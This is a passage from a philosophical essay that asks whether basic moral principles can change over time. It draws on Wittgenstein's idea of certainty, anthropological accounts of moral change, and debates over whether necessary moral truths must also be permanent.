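2. A language can exist only if its speakers generally say what they take to be true.
3. So every human society has a norm of truthfulness that people generally follow.

A hypothetical village where adults say "It's raining" whatever the weather shows why someone might accept premise 2. A child there could not learn what the words meant, because they wouldn't mean anything. The villagers also couldn't agree to always say the opposite of what they believed. If they said "It's raining" only on dry days, the words would come to mean that it was dry, and the villagers would be telling the truth.

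MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, accepts Winch's conclusion but distinguishes two rules that children learn. They learn the first, to assert something only if it is true, by learning to speak. This rule has no exceptions and is the same in every language. Even liars depend on it, since a lie can succeed only if the listener expects the truth. Adults teach the second rule when they catch a child lying, and it varies between societies. Some forbid every lie, while others permit or even require lies that protect people from persecutors, witches or foreign tax collectors. Samuel Johnson thought it permissible to lie to a murderer who asks which way his victim went, but not to a sick man to avoid alarming him.

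Winch's argument supports the first rule, but very little morality follows from it. A language can survive a great deal of lying. If the fishmongers in a town lie about how fresh their fish is, but everyone else is honest, people will still know what "fresh" means. The same is true if masters routinely lie to their slaves. The fact that people generally tell the truth does not show that a fishmonger ought to tell it on a particular occasion.

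A rule can also be essential to an activity without being a moral rule. Chess depends on rules about how bishops move, but a child who moves one sideways has done nothing morally wrong, whereas a player who does it while his opponent isn't looking has cheated. Mary Catherine Gormally, whom MacIntyre quotes, calls a lie "a cheating move in the language-game of truth telling" and thinks that the concept of assertion already carries moral weight. She may be right that liars cheat, but we need a further principle to determine when this wrongs someone, and people have long disagreed about that. MacIntyre describes one tradition, which includes Aquinas and Kant, that treats every lie as an offence against truth itself. Another, which runs from Plato to Mill, holds that lying is wrong because it damages trust, and therefore allows exceptions. Someone in either tradition can accept all of Winch's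 argument.

The argument does rule out a period when people had language but did not yet expect one another to tell the truth. That expectation may be the best example of a norm that all societies share, though it is no older than language.

### Convictions that nobody argues for

In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers statements such as "I have two hands" and "The earth existed long before I was born." People don't normally base these beliefs on evidence, because any evidence they could give would be no more certain than the beliefs themselves. Wittgenstein compares such beliefs to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn.

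The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that we have moral certainties of this kind. His main example is that it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody. *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist* explains that, in his view, these certainties are unreflective and show in how people act, and no reasonable moral agent can doubt them. Most bus passengers, for example, have never had to decide not to kill the person in the next seat. If a philosopher offered them a proof that killing that person was permissible, they would assume the proof contained a mistake. Julia Hermann, who also defends the idea of moral certainty, stresses that people acquire it by becoming competent at moral life, much as they learn any other practice.

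Being certain of a principle doesn't make it basic. I am more certain that two and two make four than of any axioms a logician might derive it from, yet it may be true because of those axioms. Similarly, killing may be wrong because of some deeper principle about harm, even if we seem surer that it is wrong than of any explanation why.

*Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties* objects that the supposed certainty about killing has many exceptions, and gives two cases of euthanasia as examples. Suppose a dying woman is in agony and begs her doctor to end her life. She is innocent and threatens nobody, but reasonable people disagree about whether it would be wrong to do as she asks. Pleasants might reply that even "I have two hands" is open to doubt in special circumstances, such as when someone wakes up in hospital after an explosion. But that person can settle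 the matter by looking, whereas people still disagree about euthanasia when they agree about all the facts. It would be safer to say that we are certain it is wrong to kill an innocent person *who wants to live*.

### Can the frame shift?

According to Fairhurst's *Some concerns about the idea of basic moral certainty* (2023), Pleasants thinks that basic moral certainties are natural and universal, while two of his critics, Brice and Rummens, argue that they belong to particular cultures and periods. Wittgenstein thought that certainties could shift. He compared them to a riverbed, partly of hard rock and partly of sand, which moves much more slowly than the water. He treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, and that certainty has changed since he died in 1951.

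In that case, the fact itself changed in 1969. But people can also stop being certain of something because it was false all along. Many free Greeks argued about how to treat slaves without asking whether anyone should be a slave. They took the legitimacy of slavery for granted, and hardly anyone would defend it now. If slavery was always wrong, people's assumptions changed while the moral truth stayed the same.

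One could reply that moral principles are part of the frame. In *How do Moral Principles Figure in Moral Judgement?*, Matthias Kiesselbach treats them as rules of "grammar", in Wittgenstein's broad sense of rules for using our concepts. New situations can bring such rules into conflict. For instance, we take light to be something that makes things visible, and also to be radiation that helps us find our way using our eyes. Infra-red radiation doesn't make things visible, but with night-vision equipment it does help us find our way, so people have to revise the concept. Kiesselbach thinks something similar happens when we notice that "A promise must be kept" gives the wrong answer about a promise made under torture.

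This is a plausible account of how people improve their principles, but it doesn't show that a true principle has changed. Presumably nobody was ever bound by a promise that a torturer forced out of them. If so, the principle that every promise must be kept was false before anyone thought of the exception. We might instead redefine "promise" to exclude what people say under torture. Then "A promise must be kept" expresses a different principle from before, and neither principle has started or stopped being true.

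### A rope with no continuous fibre

Philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to moral change. Eriksen and Hämäläinen write in *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology* that philosophers since Plato have generally preferred to look for what is universal and unchanging. Eriksen and Hämäläinen give a minor example of moral change from the COVID-19 pandemic, when families who had felt obliged to visit elderly relatives at Diwali, Eid or Christmas came under pressure to stay away. The values behind this change may have stayed the same, as with the duty to stay at home in an epidemic. They contrast such cases with radical changes, which transform the moral framework itself, as happened to the Crow people of North America during and after the colonization of their land.

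The Crow example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear. A Crow warrior could show courage by planting a special stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat from it. Once the Crow were confined to a reservation and could no longer fight their enemies, nothing anyone did could count as planting the stick in this sense. This was a great loss, but it does not follow that a basic principle changed. The Crow may still have had reason to be brave for one another's sake, and have had to find out what bravery now required.

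Hämäläinen (2020) argues in *A Case for Moral History* that Wittgenstein's followers have neglected history too. She thinks they rely too heavily on examples in which one person recognises another as a fellow creature. Killing a harmless stranger is roughly this kind of example. Someone who thinks mostly about such cases will probably see morality as more fixed than someone who thinks about marriage or honour.

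An earlier paper by Hämäläinen, *Three Metaphors Toward a Conception of Moral Change* (2017), discusses surgery on infants whose bodies are neither clearly male nor clearly female. Parents and doctors may see the operation as helping the child, but if they start to question whether everyone has to be either male or female, it can look like mutilation. Hämäläinen calls this shift a "tipping point" and notes that people on both sides of it may care equally about the child's happiness. The example fits well with the view that basic principles are fixed, because concern for the child's happiness can stay the same while opinions of the surgery change. If society has changed so that these children can now live well without surgery, their parents' duties may have changed too. But if the children always could have, people have only corrected a mistake.

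Hämäläinen also compares morality to a rope, adapting Wittgenstein's remark that a thread's strength comes from many overlapping fibres and doesn't require one that runs its whole length. In the West, for example, equality and mutual respect have largely replaced female chastity and submissiveness as ideals, yet people still find morality real and binding. She doubts that even a concern for the human good has been part of morality throughout its history, because "the human good" covers so many things that it may not be a single concern, and because some medieval moralities may have valued human good only as a means to the glory of God.

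These are good reasons not to assume that any one value or norm has lasted throughout the history of morality. But one may have lasted even if morality's continuity doesn't depend on it, and a concern to limit violence is a more definite candidate than the human good. Also, these are values and norms that people live by, so even if people had replaced every one of them over the centuries, this would show only that beliefs and customs had changed, unless some of the discarded norms had been true.

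It is hard to judge this from within our own period. *Ethical Diachronicity, Metaethical (Non-)Factualism, and the later Wittgenstein* (2025) asks what it would mean for an evaluation to apply only at certain times because of its content. Drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, it concludes that a general theory of such evaluations runs into a problem of self-reference. A philosopher who claims that every framing conviction belongs to its own time presumably relies on framing convictions of her own, so she must either exempt them or admit that her theory may also be limited to its own time.

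We can still know that moral principles change, just as a passenger can know that a train is moving without getting off. But the problem makes it hard to say which of our present convictions will last, because we would have to use some of them to assess the others. The paper suggests that we can still use personal histories and fiction to consider possible cases. A good novel about a duelling family might show how a challenge could seem impossible to refuse, which a general theory may not do, but it would not show whether the duellists were right.

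### Shared norms or shared concerns?

Common morality theory, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made influential in medical ethics, holds that all morally committed people share certain norms. Their examples include not killing, telling the truth and keeping promises. More detailed codes, such as a hospital's rules about consent, can change while the shared norms stay the same.

The claim that all morally committed people accept certain norms could be true merely by definition, if we count people as morally committed only when they accept those norms. To make the theory informative, we need some other test of moral commitment, such as whether people hold themselves to standards that sometimes require sacrifice. Slave owners who deal scrupulously with one another could pass this test, yet their rule against killing may protect only people like themselves.

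The philosopher Robert Baker argues that the theory mistakes shared areas of concern for shared norms. If one society requires fathers to leave sickly newborns outside to die and another punishes fathers who do so, both have strong views about when infants may be killed, but they don't share a norm. Similarly, Britain and France both have a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but the rules differ.

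Defenders can answer that both societies accept a norm against killing *without a good reason* and disagree only about what counts as a good reason. But this norm forbids nothing until someone specifies which reasons are good. Defenders could propose a more definite rule, such as "Don't kill a healthy adult of your own community to get his purse." Probably every lasting society has had such a rule, and Hart's facts explain why. Baker's charge does not apply to this rule, but the rule leaves out infants, foreigners and slaves, about whom societies have disagreed most.

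Eriksen and Hämäläinen quote Baker's complaint that even philosophers who helped bring about moral change prefer to describe the change as a reinterpretation of common morality. For instance, someone who campaigned for doctors to get their patients' consent might say she was only applying an old norm of respect. Baker could object that earlier doctors shared her concern for patients but had no such norm, so she and her allies introduced a new one. If he is right, there is no unchanging set of norms that all morally committed people have *accepted*, though the true principles could still have stayed the same.

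## Are basic moral principles necessary truths, and would that rule out change?

On Hart's account, rules against violence are permanent only as long as people can be hurt. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles are fixed more firmly than this, because they could not have been false. Seven plus five makes twelve, and no war or revolution could have changed the total. If it is just as impossible for cruelty for fun to be permissible, then it can hardly have been permissible in 1200. The argument is short:

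1. Basic moral principles are necessary, meaning that they hold in every possible situation.
2. Whatever is necessary is true at every time.
3. So basic moral principles hold at every time, and none of them can begin or end.

Premise 1 applies only to basic principles. In *Against Moral Contingentism*, Väyrynen (2021) points out that many moral principles could have been false. Kicking dogs for fun is wrong, but it might not have been if dogs had shells like armadillos and didn't mind being kicked. Väyrynen calls such principles "impure" because their truth depends on non-moral facts that could have been different. Candidates for "pure" principles include Kant's categorical imperative and the utilitarian greatest happiness principle.

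One reason to believe premise 1 is the way philosophers test principles. If someone proposes that we should always do whatever saves the most lives, a critic may describe a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others. Replying that no surgeon has ever done this would not defend the principle. A merely possible case counts against it, which makes sense if the principle is supposed to hold in all possible cases.

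### Does necessity guarantee permanence?

A truth can hold at all times without being necessary, which means true in every possible world, or every complete way things might have been. Kagan's example of a moral code that every society happens to accept showed this. Dorr and Goodman (2018) give another example in *Diamonds are Forever*. It is always true that it sometimes rains, but there might never have been any rain.

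The argument against change relies on the opposite inference, from "necessary" to "always true". Dorr and Goodman call this principle Perpetuity. It seems obvious, since it amounts to saying that nothing impossible ever happens, but they were surprised to find that several leading theories of time and possibility imply that it is false. We can see why by drawing a grid with a row for each possible history and a column for each time. Suppose the claim "People owe a guest a meal" had this pattern:

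| | Yesterday | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The actual history** | True | True | False |
| **A history without printing** | False | True | True |
| **A history without farming** | True | True | False |

In the logical systems of David Kaplan and Kit Fine, a claim is necessary today if it is true today in every row. The claim about guests passes this test, although in the actual history it will be false tomorrow. Dorr and Goodman object that these systems can't allow for some ways time itself might have been different. For example, every row has the same columns, but presumably time could have ended sooner. A simpler reason to side with them is that if the claim about guests will be false tomorrow, then it is possible for it to be false, and it seems odd to call it necessary.

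McGinn goes further in *Necessity and Change* and says that supposing a necessary truth could change is a kind of category mistake, like supposing that a number could dream. This supports premise 2, but it doesn't show that asking whether moral principles change is confused, because premise 1 would first have to be true.

Other kinds of necessity don't guarantee permanence. Dorr and Goodman describe a "historical" sense in which all truths about the past are necessary, roughly because nobody can undo them now. "It has rained at least once" is necessary in this sense, but it was false before the first rain. The ancient philosopher Diodorus Cronus held that only what is or will be the case is possible, which implies that whatever is true now and always will be is necessary, even if it used to be false. On his view, a principle that began to hold in 1700 and never lapses would be necessary today.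 People who feel that there can be no going back on human rights may have something like this in mind, which is compatible with those rights having had a beginning.

### Swinburne's argument for necessary principles

In *Necessary Moral Principles* (2015), the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that anyone who believes in objective moral truths should accept that some of them are necessary. He relied on supervenience, the thesis that there is no moral difference without a non-moral one. With an invented example, the argument goes roughly like this:

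1. A nurse acted wrongly when he stole morphine from a patient in agony. This truth is contingent, because he might not have stolen it.
2. His act was wrong because of its non-moral features, such as the patient's pain.
3. Any act with exactly the same non-moral features, in any possible situation, would also be wrong.
4. So it is a necessary truth that all acts with those features are wrong.
5. Many of the features, such as the colour of the curtains, are irrelevant. By leaving them out, we can reach a general principle, for instance that it is wrong to take away someone's pain relief for one's own pleasure.

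Swinburne adds that we can discover such principles by thinking, whereas it took experiments to discover that water is H2O. He concludes that they are logically necessary in a broad sense, so anyone who denies one is committed to a contradiction. He had defended a similar view in 1981. Rahimi (2008), in *Swinburne on the Euthyphro Dilemma*, calls the 1981 view unprecedented and discusses the difficulties of treating general moral principles as logical truths. An obvious difficulty is that a utilitarian who approves of the surgeon doesn't seem to contradict himself, as he would if he said a triangle had four sides.

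Swinburne could reply that some contradictions are hard to spot. He thinks people learn what moral goodness is from examples, and he conjectures that most people alive today have acquired the same concept from different examples. If so, they should eventually agree, provided they keep adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. He takes this as a strong sign that the principles they would agree on are logically necessary.

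This conjecture is only about people today. Medieval people might have learned the word "good" from such different examples that they had a different concept. But that would not be a change in any moral principle, just as arithmetic did not change when "a billion" in Britain went from meaning a million million to usually meaning a thousand million.

A believer in basic change can accept steps 1 to 4. Suppose a woman brings up an injury she has forgiven, in a village where people have only recently begun to forgive injuries. The features of her act include the village's new practice. Step 4 therefore gives a necessary truth about all acts with exactly those features, and this truth already held when nobody in the village forgave anyone. But it concerns one extremely detailed situation, and in step 5 we still have to decide which details we can leave out. If the practice has to stay in, the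 general principle will include a social condition. Supervenience doesn't settle whether that principle explains why the woman acted wrongly or only summarizes cases like hers.

### Comparing acts centuries apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* traces the general idea to R. M. Hare's work in 1952. We can state a version of it for times:

*If two acts at different times are alike in every non-moral respect, they are alike morally.*

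Suppose one bank manager embezzles her customers' savings in 1926 and another does so in 2026. The customers trust their managers equally and lose the same amount, and the laws and customs are the same. Then either both managers act wrongly or neither does. The thesis therefore rules out a prohibition on embezzlement that expired between these dates while everything else stayed the same. But it allows the prohibition to expire if society also changes, for example through a new custom under which savers expect managers to take some of their savings.

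If the date counts as a non-moral respect, no two acts at different times are alike in every non-moral respect, and the thesis rules out nothing. The duty of easy rescue could lapse at noon for no reason, because every later act would differ from every earlier one in its time. So we should leave dates out of the comparison. Väyrynen thinks it doesn't matter in itself that one person kills on Tuesday and another on Thursday. A day can matter only because of something else about it, for instance that a shopkeeper promised to open then.

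The past is harder to leave out. If two people each hand a neighbour ten dollars, one may be repaying a loan and the other making a gift, and the only difference is what happened earlier. But if the whole past counts, the later bank manager's act always has more history behind it, so two acts at different times could match only in a very strange universe, such as one that had always repeated itself exactly. The thesis would again rule out almost nothing.

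A sensible compromise would be to count only the parts of the past that bear on the act, such as what the manager told her customers, and not the age of the universe. But we already need views about what matters morally to decide which parts those are. In any case, the thesis is compatible with the position of someone like Raz, who accepts that moral differences have explanations and doesn't claim that principles change merely because time passes.

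### A principle with a date in it

Suppose that until 1700 people had a basic duty to side with their relatives in a quarrel, and that since then they have had a basic duty to side with whoever is in the right. Someone who denies that basic principles can change could restate this as a single principle: "At any time, side with your relatives if it is before 1700, and with whoever is in the right if it is 1700 or later." This principle was true in 1500 and is true now, so it may seem that nothing basic has changed.

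But we could explain away any change this way. The sentence "The water in the kettle is at 20 degrees at noon and 100 degrees at five past" may be true all day, even though the water gets hotter in those five minutes.

Propositional eternalists think that every true proposition is always true. On a common version of this view, a complete statement of a truth includes the time it is about. Dorr and Goodman say that Perpetuity is then true but uninteresting, and the same applies to the argument from necessity. It would always be true that relatives came first in 1500 and that they did not in 1900. Both might even be necessary truths. But people's most basic duties would still have differed between those two years, which is what most of us mean when we say that a basic principle has changed.

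The restated principle, like the rule that told people to fight duels before 1800 and go to court afterwards, doesn't explain why their duties changed. It may not even qualify as a moral principle. Bhogal says in *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism* that it is natural to think that moral principles apply always and everywhere and are not about specific individuals. A principle that singles out the year 1700 seems as suspicious as one that singles out Napoleon. But if a year can't make a basic moral difference, the change we imagined also couldn't have happened merely because 1700 arrived.

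It may help to replace the date with a social condition. Perhaps impartial courts became common around 1700, and before then anyone without relatives to back him was at the mercy of a neighbour with five brothers. The condition could be that there are courts now, or that there have ever been courts, and these give different results:

| What the principle mentions | An island in 1750 that has never had courts | A country in 1900 after its courts have collapsed |
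|---|---|---|
| **The year 1700** | Side with whoever is in the right | Side with whoever is in the right |
| **Whether there are courts now** | Side with your relatives | Side with your relatives |
| **Whether there have ever been courts** | Side with your relatives | Side with whoever is in the right |

The dated principle seems wrong about the island, where nothing changed in 1700. The principle about present courts is more plausible, because relatives can protect people when nobody else will. But this explanation relies on the further principle that we should protect those who depend on us, so the duty to side with relatives would not have been basic. The third principle resembles Raz's view that a value can outlast the practice that created it. We would want to know why courts that no longer protect anyone should still affect what people owe their relatives. If nobody can explain this,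 the third principle is no better as an explanation than the dated one.

### Could have been otherwise

Some philosophers reject premise 1. In "The Varieties of Necessity" (2002), Fine argued that necessity has three distinct sources: "the identity of things, the natural order, and the normative order" (quoted in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*). A widow must have had a spouse because of what a widow is. A dropped stone must fall because of the laws of nature. People must not torture one another for fun because of the normative order. Fine thought we can't reduce any of these kinds of necessity to the others. A moral principle could therefore be necessary in its own way even if it was false in some possible world, just as a dropped stone must fall even though the laws of nature might have been different.

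Rosen (2020), in *What Is Normative Necessity?*, develops the idea. He calls a truth normatively necessary if it would have been true however the non-normative facts had been. This is close to Cohen's idea of a fact-insensitive principle, though Cohen's idea is about what a principle rests on. Rosen thinks that basic moral principles are normatively necessary. He also argues that moral facts do not supervene on non-moral facts as a matter of metaphysical necessity, the strict kind that premise 1 requires. The argument goes roughly like this:

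1. A truth is metaphysically necessary only if it follows from the natures of things.
2. Moral properties are not natural properties, and we can't define them in terms of natural properties.
3. So the natures of pain and wrongness don't guarantee that it is wrong to cause pain for fun.
4. So there is a possible world exactly like ours in every non-moral respect where it is not wrong to cause pain for fun.

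If Rosen is right, step 3 of Swinburne's argument is false. Rosen can still accept a weaker form of supervenience, on which, under any given set of moral laws, acts with the same non-moral properties have the same moral properties.

Premise 2 of Rosen's argument is easy to dispute. Even if we can't define wrongness in terms of pain, it might be part of the nature of wrongness that causing pain for fun is wrong.

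Even if moral principles could have been otherwise, it doesn't follow that they could *become* otherwise. A woman born in Leeds might have been born in York, but nothing that happens now could make York her birthplace. Similarly, most philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different, but few expect them to change. If Perpetuity is true, then only contingent truths can change, so Rosen's view removes one obstacle to moral change, but it provides no evidence that moral principles do change.

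Rosen's view leaves very little room for basic moral principles to change. Suppose a principle held in 1500 and was normatively necessary. It would then still have held in 1500 if society had been exactly as it actually was in 1800, with the same practices and the same kind of past. The real 1800 differs from this imaginary 1500 only in its date. If dates don't matter in themselves, the principle also held in 1800, and by the same reasoning it holds in every other year.

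Someone who thinks that basic principles change along with society should therefore deny that they are all normatively necessary. They have to say that some principles are true partly because of how people live but do not rest on any further moral principle. Such principles would be both basic and impure in Väyrynen's sense, which Cohen thought was impossible. If Raz is right that an analogy can explain a new principle, it is possible, and premise 1 is false for a reason unrelated to Fine's normative order.

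### Wayne's world and his grandson's

Väyrynen's objection to Rosen's view also matters for change over time. He imagines a counterpart, Wayne, who lives in another possible world and is just like him in every non-moral respect. In Väyrynen's world it is wrong to push a person in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five others, but in Wayne's world it is right. Väyrynen asks why each of them should follow the moral law of his own world. The usual arguments for and against pushing are about matters such as whether killing is worse than letting die, not about which world the trolley is in, so if they are convincing in one world, they should be convincing in the other. Which law each man must live by seems to be a matter of chance, and we need to know why a law assigned this way has more authority than a club's ban on sneakers.

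The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who argues that moral laws are contingent, compares them to the laws of nature. If the laws of nature could have been different, there may be no deep explanation of why they hold in our world, and this doesn't trouble us. Väyrynen replies that his problem is about justification, which doesn't arise for laws of nature because nobody has to ask whether to follow the law of gravity or some rival law.

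Bhogal suggests that the problem of moral authority is just as hard if Wayne's world is impossible. If someone worries that God's commands are arbitrary, adding that God gives them necessarily doesn't help. This seems a good reply about other possible worlds, because the two sides disagree only about how to classify a world where nobody actually lives.

It is less convincing about changes within our own world. Suppose that pushing the person in front of the trolley was wrong until 1950 and has been right since, and that nothing else has changed. Then Wayne and his grandson really did live under opposite laws, and the grandson can ask why he should push someone when all the arguments against it are as good as they were in Wayne's day. So Väyrynen's argument is strong evidence against unexplained changes in basic principles, but much weaker evidence against changes that accompany new social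 conditions. Väyrynen allows that relativists, and others who think even the most fundamental norms depend on non-moral facts, might answer the objection by pointing to differences that matter to us.

*Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* raises another problem for Rosen. On the kind of realism he defends, persons are especially valuable. If this is contingent, and so is the existence of persons, it is a remarkable coincidence that the universe contains the very beings that are valuable under its moral laws. One way to avoid the coincidence is to say that the value of persons came into being with them, as the excellence of opera did with opera. But Rosen can't say this about a basic principle, because its truth would then depend on a non-moral fact.

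Bhogal asks why so many philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessary but that the laws of nature are contingent. Bhogal isn't sure they are right but suggests a reason for their view. Suppose that moral principles were an extra ingredient of the universe that connected pain with wrongness. Without it, a man would have no duty to comfort his partner when she was in pain. This seems morally mistaken, because her pain is reason enough to comfort her. If so, the connection between pain and wrongness may lie in their natures, which would make the principle necessary.

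The same test works for change over time. It is just as objectionable to say that nobody would have to comfort anyone on Friday if the extra ingredient disappeared on Thursday. But it is not objectionable to say that friendship would not have included a duty to keep secrets if people had never begun to confide in their friends. The test therefore supports the view that principles about pain are permanent, but leaves open whether principles about particular relationships can begin. Opponents of basic change will answer that the duty to keep secrets seems to depend on a social practice only because it was never basic.
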